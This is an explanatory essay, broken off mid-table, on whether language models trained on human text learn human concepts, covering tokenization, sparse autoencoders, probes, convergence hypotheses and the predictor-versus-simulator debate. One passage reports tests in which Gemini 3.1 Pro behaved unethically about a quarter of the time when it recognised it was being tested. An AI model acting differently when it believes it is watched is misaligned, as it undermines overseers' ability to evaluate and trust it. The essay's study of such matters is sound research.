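# Whether training on human language forces language models to adopt human concepts

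## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies and research groups build one by feeding a neural network an enormous amount of writing and adjusting the network until it predicts well what comes next. People wrote nearly all of this text. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte English collection described in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), mixes web pages with scientific articles, patents, books, film subtitles and chat logs.

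People sort the world they write about into categories such as bridges, debts, Tuesdays and grudges. Some researchers argue that a language model that predicts their writing well must end up using much the same categories. Others answer that good prediction also depends on things hardly anyone has a word for, such as the pieces software splits a rare word into. Training produces a model's internal distinctions without engineers specifying them, so researchers have to find out afterwards what they are.

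### Tokens and the prediction task

Before a model processes any text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, or a few characters. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives four characters, or three-quarters of a word, as a rough average for English.

Tokenizers split text by frequency, and the pieces match units of meaning only by accident. A common method starts from single characters, merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and repeats this many times, so frequent words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the result for a sentence about the musician Chuck Mangione. "Chuck" is one token, but "Mangione" is split into "Mang" and "ione". The word "trumpet" is one token, while "flugelhorn" is split into " fl", "ug", "el"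 and "horn", with the first piece including the space before it. Spaces and capitals count, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens, though readers would see them as the same word.

In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training penalises it according to the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

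loss = −ln p(actual next token)

Jurafsky and Martin use the example phrase "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the next word in the text is "all", the loss is 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss would have been 1.83 if the model had given "that" a probability of 0.16. Training then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "that" more probable.

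The formula uses only the probability that the model assigns to the right token. A model that groups roses, dahlias and peonies together as flowers will have a lower loss on a sentence that ends "I was surrounded by flowers". Correctly predicting a comma or a line break lowers the loss on the same scale. The formula has no term that favours the distinctions people make. Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, but the argument about human concepts mainly concerns this first stage.

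### Tools for looking inside

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token alone. Each layer computes a result from it and adds that result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the initial code and the results of all the layers so far.

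Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. Each head reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to that of another. Without them, a transformer could predict the next token only from the current one, so it could learn at best patterns such as "Obama" often following "Barack".

A feature is a direction or region in these vectors that represents some property of the text or the upcoming output. This definition is loose, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, lists the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's most significant open questions. Single neurons are poor candidates for features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

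To find features without deciding beforehand what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites each of the model's vectors x as a sum of entries d₁, d₂ and so on from a large learned dictionary, plus a constant b:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

A penalty during training keeps almost all of the weights f at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found fewer than 300 entries active on the average token. People or other language models then label an entry by reading the passages where it is active.

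To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, labels examples of it, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's record. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of parts of speech. If the classifier can assign them correctly in sentences outside its training set, the vectors probably carry that information. A probe can find only the properties that researchers think to test. It can also succeed on information that the model never uses, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

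In ablation, researchers delete part of the model's internal state, often by setting it to zero, and see which behaviour suffers. Activation patching instead replaces that part with the state from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's internal state reflects the landmark, the fact that the sentence is in English and the fact that it concerns a location, and an ablation may damage any of these. Patching in the state from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and holds the rest fixed. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the patched part had something to do with the landmark.

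### What could count as having a human concept

One question is whether a model picks out the same things as people do. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. To count as a feature for the bridge, it has to be sensitive, meaning active whenever the bridge comes up, however it is described. It also has to be specific, since a feature that responded equally to every famous landmark would not be a feature for the bridge in particular. To test specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model rate roughly a thousand passages. Those that activated the feature strongly all fitted the label, while some that activated it weakly were about other sights in San Francisco. Sensitivity was harder to measure. They checked that the feature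 responded to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and left further testing for later work.

*Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) separates a concept's representational role, which is to let its owner recognise instances, from its inferential role, which is to link it to other concepts. Someone who could not recognise a platypus may still know that it is a mammal, so an experiment that measures one role does not measure the other.

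Representation may also depend on how the model uses a feature. On several philosophical accounts, a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge only if it helps produce the model's behaviour concerning the bridge. When Templeton and colleagues forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the forced value is far outside the feature's normal range. Beckmann and Queloz draw a further point from the model's reply. A concept can be misapplied, and on their view training plausibly gives a model's internal states functions definite enough for some applications to count as errors.

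*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025), which is about human minds, treats having a concept as a matter of degree. The same seems sensible for a model that recognises nearly all the right instances of a concept but does less with them than a person would, so we should not expect a yes-or-no answer.

### Three claims

"Language models have human concepts" can mean at least three things. The weak claim is that a model trained on human text must come to represent the concepts people use. The strong claim is that such a model represents only human concepts. The structural claim is that the model's concepts are related to one another by similarity and category in the same way people's are.

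Evidence for one of these claims may not bear on the others. The Golden Gate Bridge feature supports the weak claim in a single case, but it is compatible with there being a million unrecognisable features around it. A single feature with no human counterpart would refute the strong claim but not the weak one. The structural claim can fail where the weak one holds, since a model could tell dogs, wolves and sofas apart without error and still place dogs nearer to sofas than to wolves, because dogs and sofas so often appear in the same sentences. And if a model's similarities matched human ones across a hundred nouns, that would not show what else the model represents.

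Failing to find a feature for a concept is also poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Their dictionaries also accounted for as little as 65% of the variance in the model's vectors. Even if every feature in such a dictionary had a plain English name, the strong claim would remain unsettled, because the unexplained part might contain something without such a name.

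The weak claim also contains the word "must". Finding a human concept in one trained model shows that training can produce it, but showing that human text forces it on a model requires a theoretical argument or a comparison with models trained on something else.

### Named, describable and undescribed features

For most purposes, features can be sorted into three grades by how easily people can talk about them. A named feature already has a word or phrase for it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". A describable feature has no such name but can be described in a sentence. For example, Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to a particular position in a list, regardless of the item there. An undescribed feature is one that nobody has described so far, though someone may later.

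The line between the first two grades is not sharp. One feature in the same study is labelled "code error". The researchers had to test it on misspelt variable names, division by zero, several programming languages and typing mistakes in ordinary English before they knew roughly what the label covered. It did not respond to the mistakes in ordinary English. The grades also depend on the speaker, since programmers and printers have words that other people lack.

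All of this turns up in quite ordinary text. Suppose a model has processed the following forwarded email, which breaks off in the middle of a word:

```
Subject: Fwd: tonight

Can you help them? M.

> Hi all,
>
> Chuck has dropped his horn down the stairs, and the
> concert is tonight. Does anyone have a flug
```

With the tokenizer from the Mangione example, the next token is "el". Several things would help a model predict it or the tokens soon after it.

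| What helps | What it makes more likely | Is there an everyday name? |
|---|---|---|
| The subject matter | The name of a brass instrument | Yes: "music", "concert", "horn" |
| The writer | Informal English, then thanks and a first name | Yes for the parts ("friend", "musician", "worried"); the combination takes a phrase |
| The ">" at the start of each quoted line | Another ">" after the next line break | Partly: email users speak of "quoted text", but the rule takes a sentence |
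| The way the word is cut into tokens | "el" after " fl" and "ug", then "horn" | No; it takes a sentence |

The width of the quoted lines would also help, because a line break is nearly due. Most of these clues are easy to explain to a stranger, but only the first two are part of what people would normally say the email is about. Another regularity may also help, but the table can't include it if nobody has noticed it.

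### Reading a model in human words

Researchers want to inspect a model's internal state for practical reasons, such as catching signs of dangerous behaviour before it happens. With most of their methods, they describe what they find in human words, as a label on a feature or the name of a probe. These descriptions work only to the extent that human words can express the model's concepts.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and suspect that even the shared concepts would differ on close inspection. They propose coining new words for what lies outside human vocabulary. They grant that a long enough description in existing words might do instead, but reply that this would be like having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. If most of a model's unfamiliar features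 can be described, the dispute is about convenience. Features that no one has yet described, even at length, are a more serious matter.

Wrong labels are harder to notice than missing ones. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the inputs that most strongly activate a direction often suggest a plausible explanation of it, even if the direction was chosen arbitrarily. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which describes a library of more than 33,000 concepts labelled by a language model, warns that the model may give a fluent name to texts that group together only because they share certain words. A second model that judges the name on the same evidence may well approve it.

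## Theoretical arguments that predicting human text recovers human concepts

The oldest argument for the weak claim is based on how people use words, and a recent theorem is an attempt to formalize the same intuition. A rival explanation is that people and models share concepts because they describe the same world, which would make language less important than it seems.

### Words and their company

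In the 1950s the British linguist J.R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". The American linguist Zellig Harris argued that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. "Oboe" and "clarinet" both turn up near "orchestra" and "reed", and either can fill the gap in "She has played the … since she was nine", where "mortgage" would rarely appear. Linguists call the full range of a word's surroundings its distribution.

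If Harris was right, next-token prediction should push a model to group words much as people do. Even a huge collection of text contains "oboe" in only a few of the sentences where it could appear. If the model's vectors for "oboe" and "clarinet" are similar, what it learns about one carries over to the other, and it can give "oboe" a sensible probability in a sentence where only "clarinet" appeared in training. A model without the category would have to learn every combination separately, so on this argument, learning a language includes learning the categories that its words mark.

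But distribution also produces other groupings. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences, though they are opposites. "Oboe", "omelette" and "hour" form a group because they follow "an" instead of "a". English speakers obey that rule without effort, but few would call it a concept, and predicting text requires it as much as it requires the category of woodwind instruments.

Textbooks usually cite Harris and Firth together, but Brunila and LaViolette read both closely in *What company do words keep?* and found two quite different theories. Harris considered only linguistic forms and thought a language could be completely described by their distribution, without mentioning meaning. Firth also counted the wider setting in which people speak as part of a word's company. A model trained on text gets the kind of evidence Harris had in mind. This evidence directly yields classes of words,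 but claiming that these classes are the concepts in people's heads requires a further step.

### A theorem about next-token prediction

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, begin with a simplified account of how text comes about. Behind every passage stand some concepts, such as its topic, tense and tone. The letter c stands for one combination of their values. These concepts are latent variables, meaning that they help to determine the text but do not appear in it. They produce both the context x and the next token y:

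p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

The sum runs over every possible combination c. The formula multiplies p(x | c) by p(y | c) because the context and the next token are assumed to be independent once c is fixed.

Suppose there are only two topics, cooking and chemistry, and they are equally common. The context is the single word "salt", which is twice as likely in a text about cooking. Bayes' rule, which works back from evidence to its probable cause, gives

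p(cooking | salt) = (½ × 2) / (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 2/3

and leaves 1/3 for chemistry. Now suppose that the next word is "pan" with probability 0.06 in cooking and 0.003 in chemistry, and that "solution" has the same two probabilities the other way round. The best possible predictions are then

p(pan | salt) = 2/3 × 0.06 + 1/3 × 0.003 = 0.041

p(solution | salt) = 2/3 × 0.003 + 1/3 × 0.06 = 0.022

A transformer arrives at its probabilities by another route. It multiplies its final vector for the context, f(x), by a stored vector g(y) for each token, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

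p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

If the model predicts perfectly, both routes must lead to the same number for every token. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two tokens, so in the example f(x)·(g(pan) − g(solution)) has to equal ln(0.041/0.022), or about 0.62. Every pair of tokens supplies an equation like this, and enough of them determine f(x). From these equations Liu and colleagues derive their main result:

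f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log probability of each combination of concepts c given the context. For "salt", the entries are ln 2/3 = −0.41 and ln 1/3 = −1.10. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all contexts, so the final vector encodes these probabilities up to a fixed linear transformation.

This would explain why the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" resembles the difference between those for "king" and "queen", and why a simple linear probe can often read off a concept. If two contexts differ in only one two-valued concept, the difference between their vectors points in a direction that A fixes for that concept.

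The result depends on several conditions. The diversity condition requires the token vectors g(y) to differ from one another in enough directions. If f(x) has 4,000 numbers, there must be 4,001 tokens whose differences span all 4,000 dimensions. Otherwise part of f(x) could change without affecting any prediction, so the predictions could not determine it. This condition is mild, since training starts from random values that almost certainly satisfy it.

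Approximate invertibility is more demanding. It requires that someone who saw the context and the next token could nearly always tell which c produced them. Liu and colleagues write ε for the probability left over after the most likely c, and the approximation improves as ε shrinks. For "salt pan", cooking has a probability of 0.04/0.041, so ε is about 0.02. For "salt solution", ε is about 0.09. A page of a recipe leaves little doubt about its topic, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer's intent may leave no trace in the words.

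To keep the error small, the proof also needs tokens that, taken alone, imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. "Pan" and "solution" would fall far short of this condition, because "pan" by itself makes cooking 95% likely and "solution" makes it 5% likely. The condition has to hold only for the tokens the proof uses, but the proof needs thousands of them for a model with long vectors. Liu and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that each concept can produce many different tokens, but it is harder to judge than the diversity condition.

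### What the theorem proves about human concepts

The algebra doesn't depend on c being a topic, and every step would still hold if we replaced cooking and chemistry with lines 60 and 80 characters wide, or with two file formats. The argument starts from the assumption that the latent variables are human concepts. In the follow-up *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) include this assumption in their definition of a concept as a latent variable whose values are human-interpretable attributes such as tense or sentiment.

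The assumption seems false for real text if it means that c contains nothing else. In the forwarded email about Chuck's flugelhorn, the tokens " fl" and "ug" are followed by "el". In the generative formula, the context can affect the next token only through c, so c has to record that the text has stopped partway through a word and where the tokenizer splits that word. A list of topics, tones and tenses would not be enough. If the theorem holds for models trained on such text, it counts against the strong claim, because the final vector must then also encode token boundaries.

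The weak claim is more plausible, because people wrote the text and their concepts presumably helped produce it. But more than one choice of c can produce the same text. For example, c might split cooking into baking and frying, or divide texts along lines that no cook would recognise. The theorem applies to any choice that meets its conditions, so it does not single out the division that people make.

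The theorem also covers only the last layer, where f(x) is combined with the token vectors. The residual stream in earlier layers could hold different quantities, as long as the last layer produces the right ones. The final vector also mixes the concepts together. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, far more than the vector has numbers, so A can't simply be inverted to recover them. *Concept Component Analysis* derives a version with a separate entry for each concept, on the stricter condition that the context alone nearly determines every concept. Even then, many different decompositions fit the same vector. To choose among them, the paper assumes that few concepts are active at once, but it warns that some solutions may capture noise or meaningless patterns.

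Liu and colleagues tested their result on simulated binary data generated from randomly connected hidden variables. A linear classifier recovered those variables more accurately when each example contained more observations. They also tested existing language models, including LLaMA-2 and Pythia, using 27 pairs of texts that differ in a single two-valued concept. For each concept, they computed the direction from one text to the other and separately trained a linear classifier. Each classifier aligned closely with the direction for its own concept and much less with the other 26, as the theorem predicts. However, people chose all 27 concepts in advance, and the theorem would predict the same outcome for 27 properties of page layout if those properties help to generate the text.

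### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, bases his explanation on the physical world rather than on language. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), is that the world itself favours certain concepts. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. In a box of bouncing balls, tiny uncertainties grow until they wipe out all information about where each ball is, while the total energy, the number of balls and the volume stay the same. Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of this kind, which keeps only the information about a system that matters far away from it.

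Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that is relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds and learning systems arrive at approximately the same summaries.

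He treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and hopes that theorems can establish much of convergence. Science provides some evidence for abstractability. The weather, the phase of the moon and a curse on the hill could all affect a sled's speed, but in practice controlling about a dozen variables is enough to make the speed repeatable. The weak claim depends most on human-compatibility, and the sled example provides little evidence for that. Physicists had to work hard to find some of the best summaries, which suggests that everyday thought does not supply them all.

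Wentworth said in the post that the tools to test the hypothesis did not yet exist. He proposed simulating physical systems, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether it matches concepts that people recognise and whether trained models learn it. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that learning algorithms can have different biases from people. Image classifiers, for example, can change their answer when a picture is altered in ways that people barely notice. Convergence on human concepts may therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as on the world.

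Wentworth's slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, extend the idea to words such as "tree", "pencil" and "apple". Things that share a summary form a cluster, and a word can name the cluster. If so, text about pencils conveys to the model a division that already exists in the world. But the natural abstraction hypothesis covers only part of what a language model has to represent. It concerns information that matters far away, while next-token prediction also rewards information that matters only for the next few characters, such as whether a word is half finished.

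### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they are trained on. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. Images and sentences are the shadows, and the events behind them are the reality. Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a network has to succeed at, the fewer representations will work, and that larger networks are better at finding the simplest of these.

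They also give a proof for an idealised world. It concerns contrastive learners, which train by telling apart observations that occurred close together from observations paired at random. For such a learner the best similarity between two observations a and b is, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If thunder and rain occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is ln 4, or 1.39. Suppose that every event produces one image and one caption, and that no two events share either. Then the images of thunder and rain occur together exactly as often as their captions do, and a learner trained on images ends up with the same table of similarities as one trained on captions. This argument is close to the distributional argument, but with events in place of words.

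In one real example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and compared the result with arrangements taken from language models. Both roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception.

Real captions, though, leave out most of what is in a picture, and some sentences, such as Huh and colleagues' example "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no picture. Huh and colleagues accept that representations can agree only as far as their inputs share information. Their proof also does not directly cover next-token prediction. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. It objects that the thing compared to Plato's forms is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This objection seems partly a matter of wording, since Huh and colleagues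 speak of a representation of the distribution over events. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that models converge on the structure that generates their observations. For a model trained on text, that structure would include writers and tokenizers as well as thunder and rain.

### How much do vision and language models agree?

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it, did the same for the captions with a language model, and calculated the share that matched. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 for chance. They left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

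Larger models can also score higher because of how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some common measures give longer vectors a positive score even when the representations are unrelated, and that taking the best match among many pairs of layers raises the score further. They corrected for both by shuffling the captions and measuring the score that remained. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models come to agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances.

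In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbours match in detail. With only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is no closer match. When they searched 15 million items instead, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, the vision model might now pick a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make. Agreement held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which tests for broad categories. They also found that among recent language models, better scores on reasoning tests no longer went with more agreement with vision models.

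Part of that fall comes from the test. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the nearest ten among 15 million are much closer together than the nearest ten among 1,024, so the larger search sets a stricter standard. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large searches, so images and text probably lead to different arrangements of the finer detail.

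Researchers still dispute the larger pattern. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items into the shortest possible network and found that models increasingly share its links, though they agree less on the lengths. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result adds less than it seems to. They also traced much of the drop in CKA to the way Gröger and colleagues corrected for choosing the best layers. With the layer fixed in advance, the trend with model size kept its direction.

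Agreement between two language models is harder to interpret. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 for models with random weights before training and 0.612 after training. It attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and the statistics of language, and finds no evidence of a common model of reality. Since raw CKA can be high for unrelated representations, these scores may reflect the measure as much as the models. They do show that a high score alone is not enough to establish where a shared representation came from.

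### Where language and the world predict different results

The two explanations agree for a concept such as "dog", because dogs are distinct in the world and English has a word for them. Concepts that meet only one of these conditions could show which explanation is right.

| Case | If shared concepts come from language | If they come from the world |
|---|---|---|
| Two languages divide something differently, as Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue | Models trained on one language each differ at that boundary | The models make much the same divisions |
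| A model trains on data without any text | It develops few human concepts | It develops many of them anyway |
| A concept depends on talk and custom, such as freedom of speech | Text models represent it as readily as "dog" | Text models represent it less reliably than physical kinds |
| Captions become longer and more detailed | Agreement with vision models stops at what people put into words | Agreement keeps rising with the information in the captions |

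If customs and conversations count as part of the world, the world explanation would also cover freedom of speech, but it would lose one of the predictions that distinguish it from other explanations.

Two studies have already tested the last row. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues found the same up to about 100 to 250 words, after which agreement between language and vision models levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Language models agreed almost perfectly with one another on the finer order of items within a category. This pattern fits a mixed answer, in which the world accounts for many of the broad categories and text for much of the detail.

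People choose what to photograph, and they tend to photograph things they have names for, so even the broad categories are not clear evidence that the structure comes from the world rather than from people. Models trained on chess games or biological sequences offer a cleaner comparison.

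## Theoretical arguments that prediction needs more than human concepts

A writer can put down whatever comes to mind, but a language model has to predict what that will be from the words so far. Some researchers and essayists conclude that the model needs distinctions that the writers of its training text did not need.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known version of the argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He uses "GPT", the name of OpenAI's series of language models, for any model trained on next-token prediction. He argues that such a model may need to be cleverer than the people who wrote its training text, and he gives several examples.

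The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", the author picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them. A model reads 8633 first, so it has to factor the number to predict the rest. Longer primes are only slightly harder to multiply, but their product soon becomes extremely hard to factor.

Hashes are an even stronger example of text that is harder to predict than to write. A hash function turns a text into a string of characters that is easy to compute, but cryptographers design it so that nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string. Some web pages list hashes, each followed by the original text. The author computed each hash from the text, but a model reading the page in order has to predict the text from the hash.

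Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting one. A person can write "seperate" by mistake, but a model that predicts the misspelling has to expect it from this writer and expect the correct spelling from a more careful one. He compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

He concludes that GPTs are trained on a different and harder task than being a human, so it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

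If this is right, it mainly weakens the strong claim that human concepts are all a model represents. The weak claim is largely unaffected, because a model that predicts the misspelling "seperate" still has to represent the word "separate" and what people use it for.

### Does a harder task require different concepts?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that human ability sets no ceiling on the task but rejected the final inference. Brains also predict what the senses will receive next, and doing this perfectly would be unlimited in difficulty too. A physicist analysing data from a particle collider, for example, needs a predictive model of vast numbers of collisions. Kulveit argued that people and GPTs differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their resource limits, and that these are where to look for differences in thinking.

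Scott Alexander makes a similar comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is thinking about numbers. In the same way, he argues, next-token prediction shaped the model but isn't what the model thinks about. He expects the strangeness to be at a lower level, in how a network stores and combines quantities, and notes that the brain cells that track location also seem to use an odd geometry. A model could then have human concepts and very unhuman machinery. But his main example is how Claude finds the end of a line, which involves counting characters. People easily understand a character count but hardly ever keep one as they read, so the example also shows a model tracking something that human readers ignore.

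A different weakness of the hash example is that training may not produce a model that can reverse hashes, even though doing so would lower the loss. Kulveit argues that a model with limited resources has to use them where they improve prediction most. Another commenter imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing about encryption, however hard the game is in principle. A model that can't reverse hashes can still learn what sorts of text people hash, such as common passwords, using only ordinary concepts.

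Kulveit argues that human errors support the opposite conclusion, because predicting mistakes may make a model more like the people who make them. No one can predict a purely random slip, but a systematic error has a cause, and the simplest way to predict it is often to reproduce the process that led to it. For example, "seperate" is close to how many people pronounce "separate", so a model that has learned something about pronunciation can more easily predict the misspelling.

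One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post objected that the conclusion depends on the task being different, and that its being harder adds little. This seems right. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is harder than multiplying two-digit numbers but requires the same concepts. Knowing that a tokenizer cuts "flugelhorn" after " fl" requires only a little memory, but few human readers have any use for it. Simple regularities like this are therefore better evidence against the strong claim than factoring or hashes, because even a model with limited resources would benefit from learning them.

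In the comments, Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that the training task keeps rewarding improvement even after a model exceeds human ability. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same point to argue against the belief that models can't surpass the cleverest human authors. But a model could surpass people by using their concepts faster or more accurately, so the narrower reading gives little reason to think it would need other concepts.

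The loss also doesn't show where a model's ability comes from. A commenter suggested comparing two ways of forecasting how a news story ends. The model can predict the ending directly, or predict what a person would write while reasoning about the ending step by step. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps, and it presumably copies some human concepts too. The commenter expected this copying to matter less as models approach perfect prediction, but thought models would transform the world well before then.

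### Predictors and simulators

Yudkowsky ends his post by denying that GPTs are "simulators", a term from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay compares a trained model to the laws of physics, which can produce a person or a rock without being either. A program can generate a story with characters by repeatedly picking a token from the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. Janus calls the model the simulator and the characters simulacra. A character may have thoroughly human beliefs and aims, but the model need not share them.

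The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because one applies to the network and the other to the text produced as a program repeatedly chooses tokens. Yudkowsky does disagree with one picture of a simulator, in which a model first acquires the ability to be anyone at all and then, with a little extra effort, selects whom to be. People can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without being a handaxe. When the thing being predicted is a person, he suspects the hard part is working out exactly who is speaking.

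*Implications Of Predicting The Next Token* (2026) treats this inference about the source as central. It compares a language model to a player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people use small clues to work out where a street photograph was taken. Its example comes from AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3. One player found that whatever trouble his character was in, he could write that he called for the chopper, and a Vietnam-era helicopter would rescue him. The line made it likely that the text was a war story, and in war stories a helicopter usually arrives when someone calls for it.

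According to the post, to predict perfectly, a model would have to narrow down the most plausible causes of every text, including the author's state of mind and the layout of the keyboard. But the post presumes that a model can often predict well enough by doing something simpler, such as understanding the scene and whose point of view it is told from. This simpler understanding uses concepts that any reader of novels has.

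*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) extends the idea to models further trained as assistants. A pure simulator has no stable character of its own, but an assistant acts repeatedly in the world and has to anticipate what users expect of it. The post therefore predicts that an assistant will develop a model of itself. As evidence, it cites Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which behaved unethically about a quarter of the time when it recognised that it was being tested. According to the post, Gemini was continuing the scenario in the way that seemed most coherent.

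In those tests, Gemini's behaviour depended on whether it took the situation to be a puzzle, a simulation or a trap. These are familiar human categories, but another language model had sorted Gemini's written reasoning into them. The result is good evidence that Gemini's interpretation of its situation affects its behaviour, but weaker evidence that its interpretations fall naturally into those categories.

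### What a predictor has to keep track of

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the difference between writing text and predicting it. It uses computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of work on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. The text comes from a hidden Markov model, a machine with a set of hidden states. At each step, the machine emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. A predictor has access only to the tokens, so even with a complete description of the machine, it has to infer which state the machine is in.

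The predictor's belief state is the list of probabilities it gives to the hidden states. After each token x, an ideal predictor updates its belief η by the rule

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

T(x) is a table that gives, for every pair of states, the probability that a machine in the first state writes x and moves to the second. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

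One example is a machine that repeats three steps: it writes 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose the predictor starts by assigning probability 1/3 to the machine being at each step, and then sees a 0.

- **The fixed 0 was due (1/3).** The machine was certain to write 0, so this case keeps its full weight of 1/3. The fixed 1 is due next.
- **The fixed 1 was due (1/3).** The machine could not have written 0, so this case drops out.
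- **The random bit was due (1/3).** The machine had an even chance of writing 0, so this case keeps a weight of 1/6. The fixed 0 is due next.

The remaining weights add up to 1/2. Dividing each by this total gives a probability of 2/3 that the fixed 1 is due and 1/3 that the fixed 0 is due. If the machine then writes another 0, it must be the fixed 0, so the next symbol is certain to be 1.

The machine is always in one definite state, which determines which of its three steps comes next. The predictor can be unsure of that state, and may give one state a probability of two-thirds and another one-third. Working through every possible opening in the same way gives seven belief states for the predictor, three certain and four uncertain.

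Some of the seven differ even though they give the same prediction for the next token:

| Tokens seen so far | Belief about what is due | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 for each step | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random bit | 1/2 | 1 |
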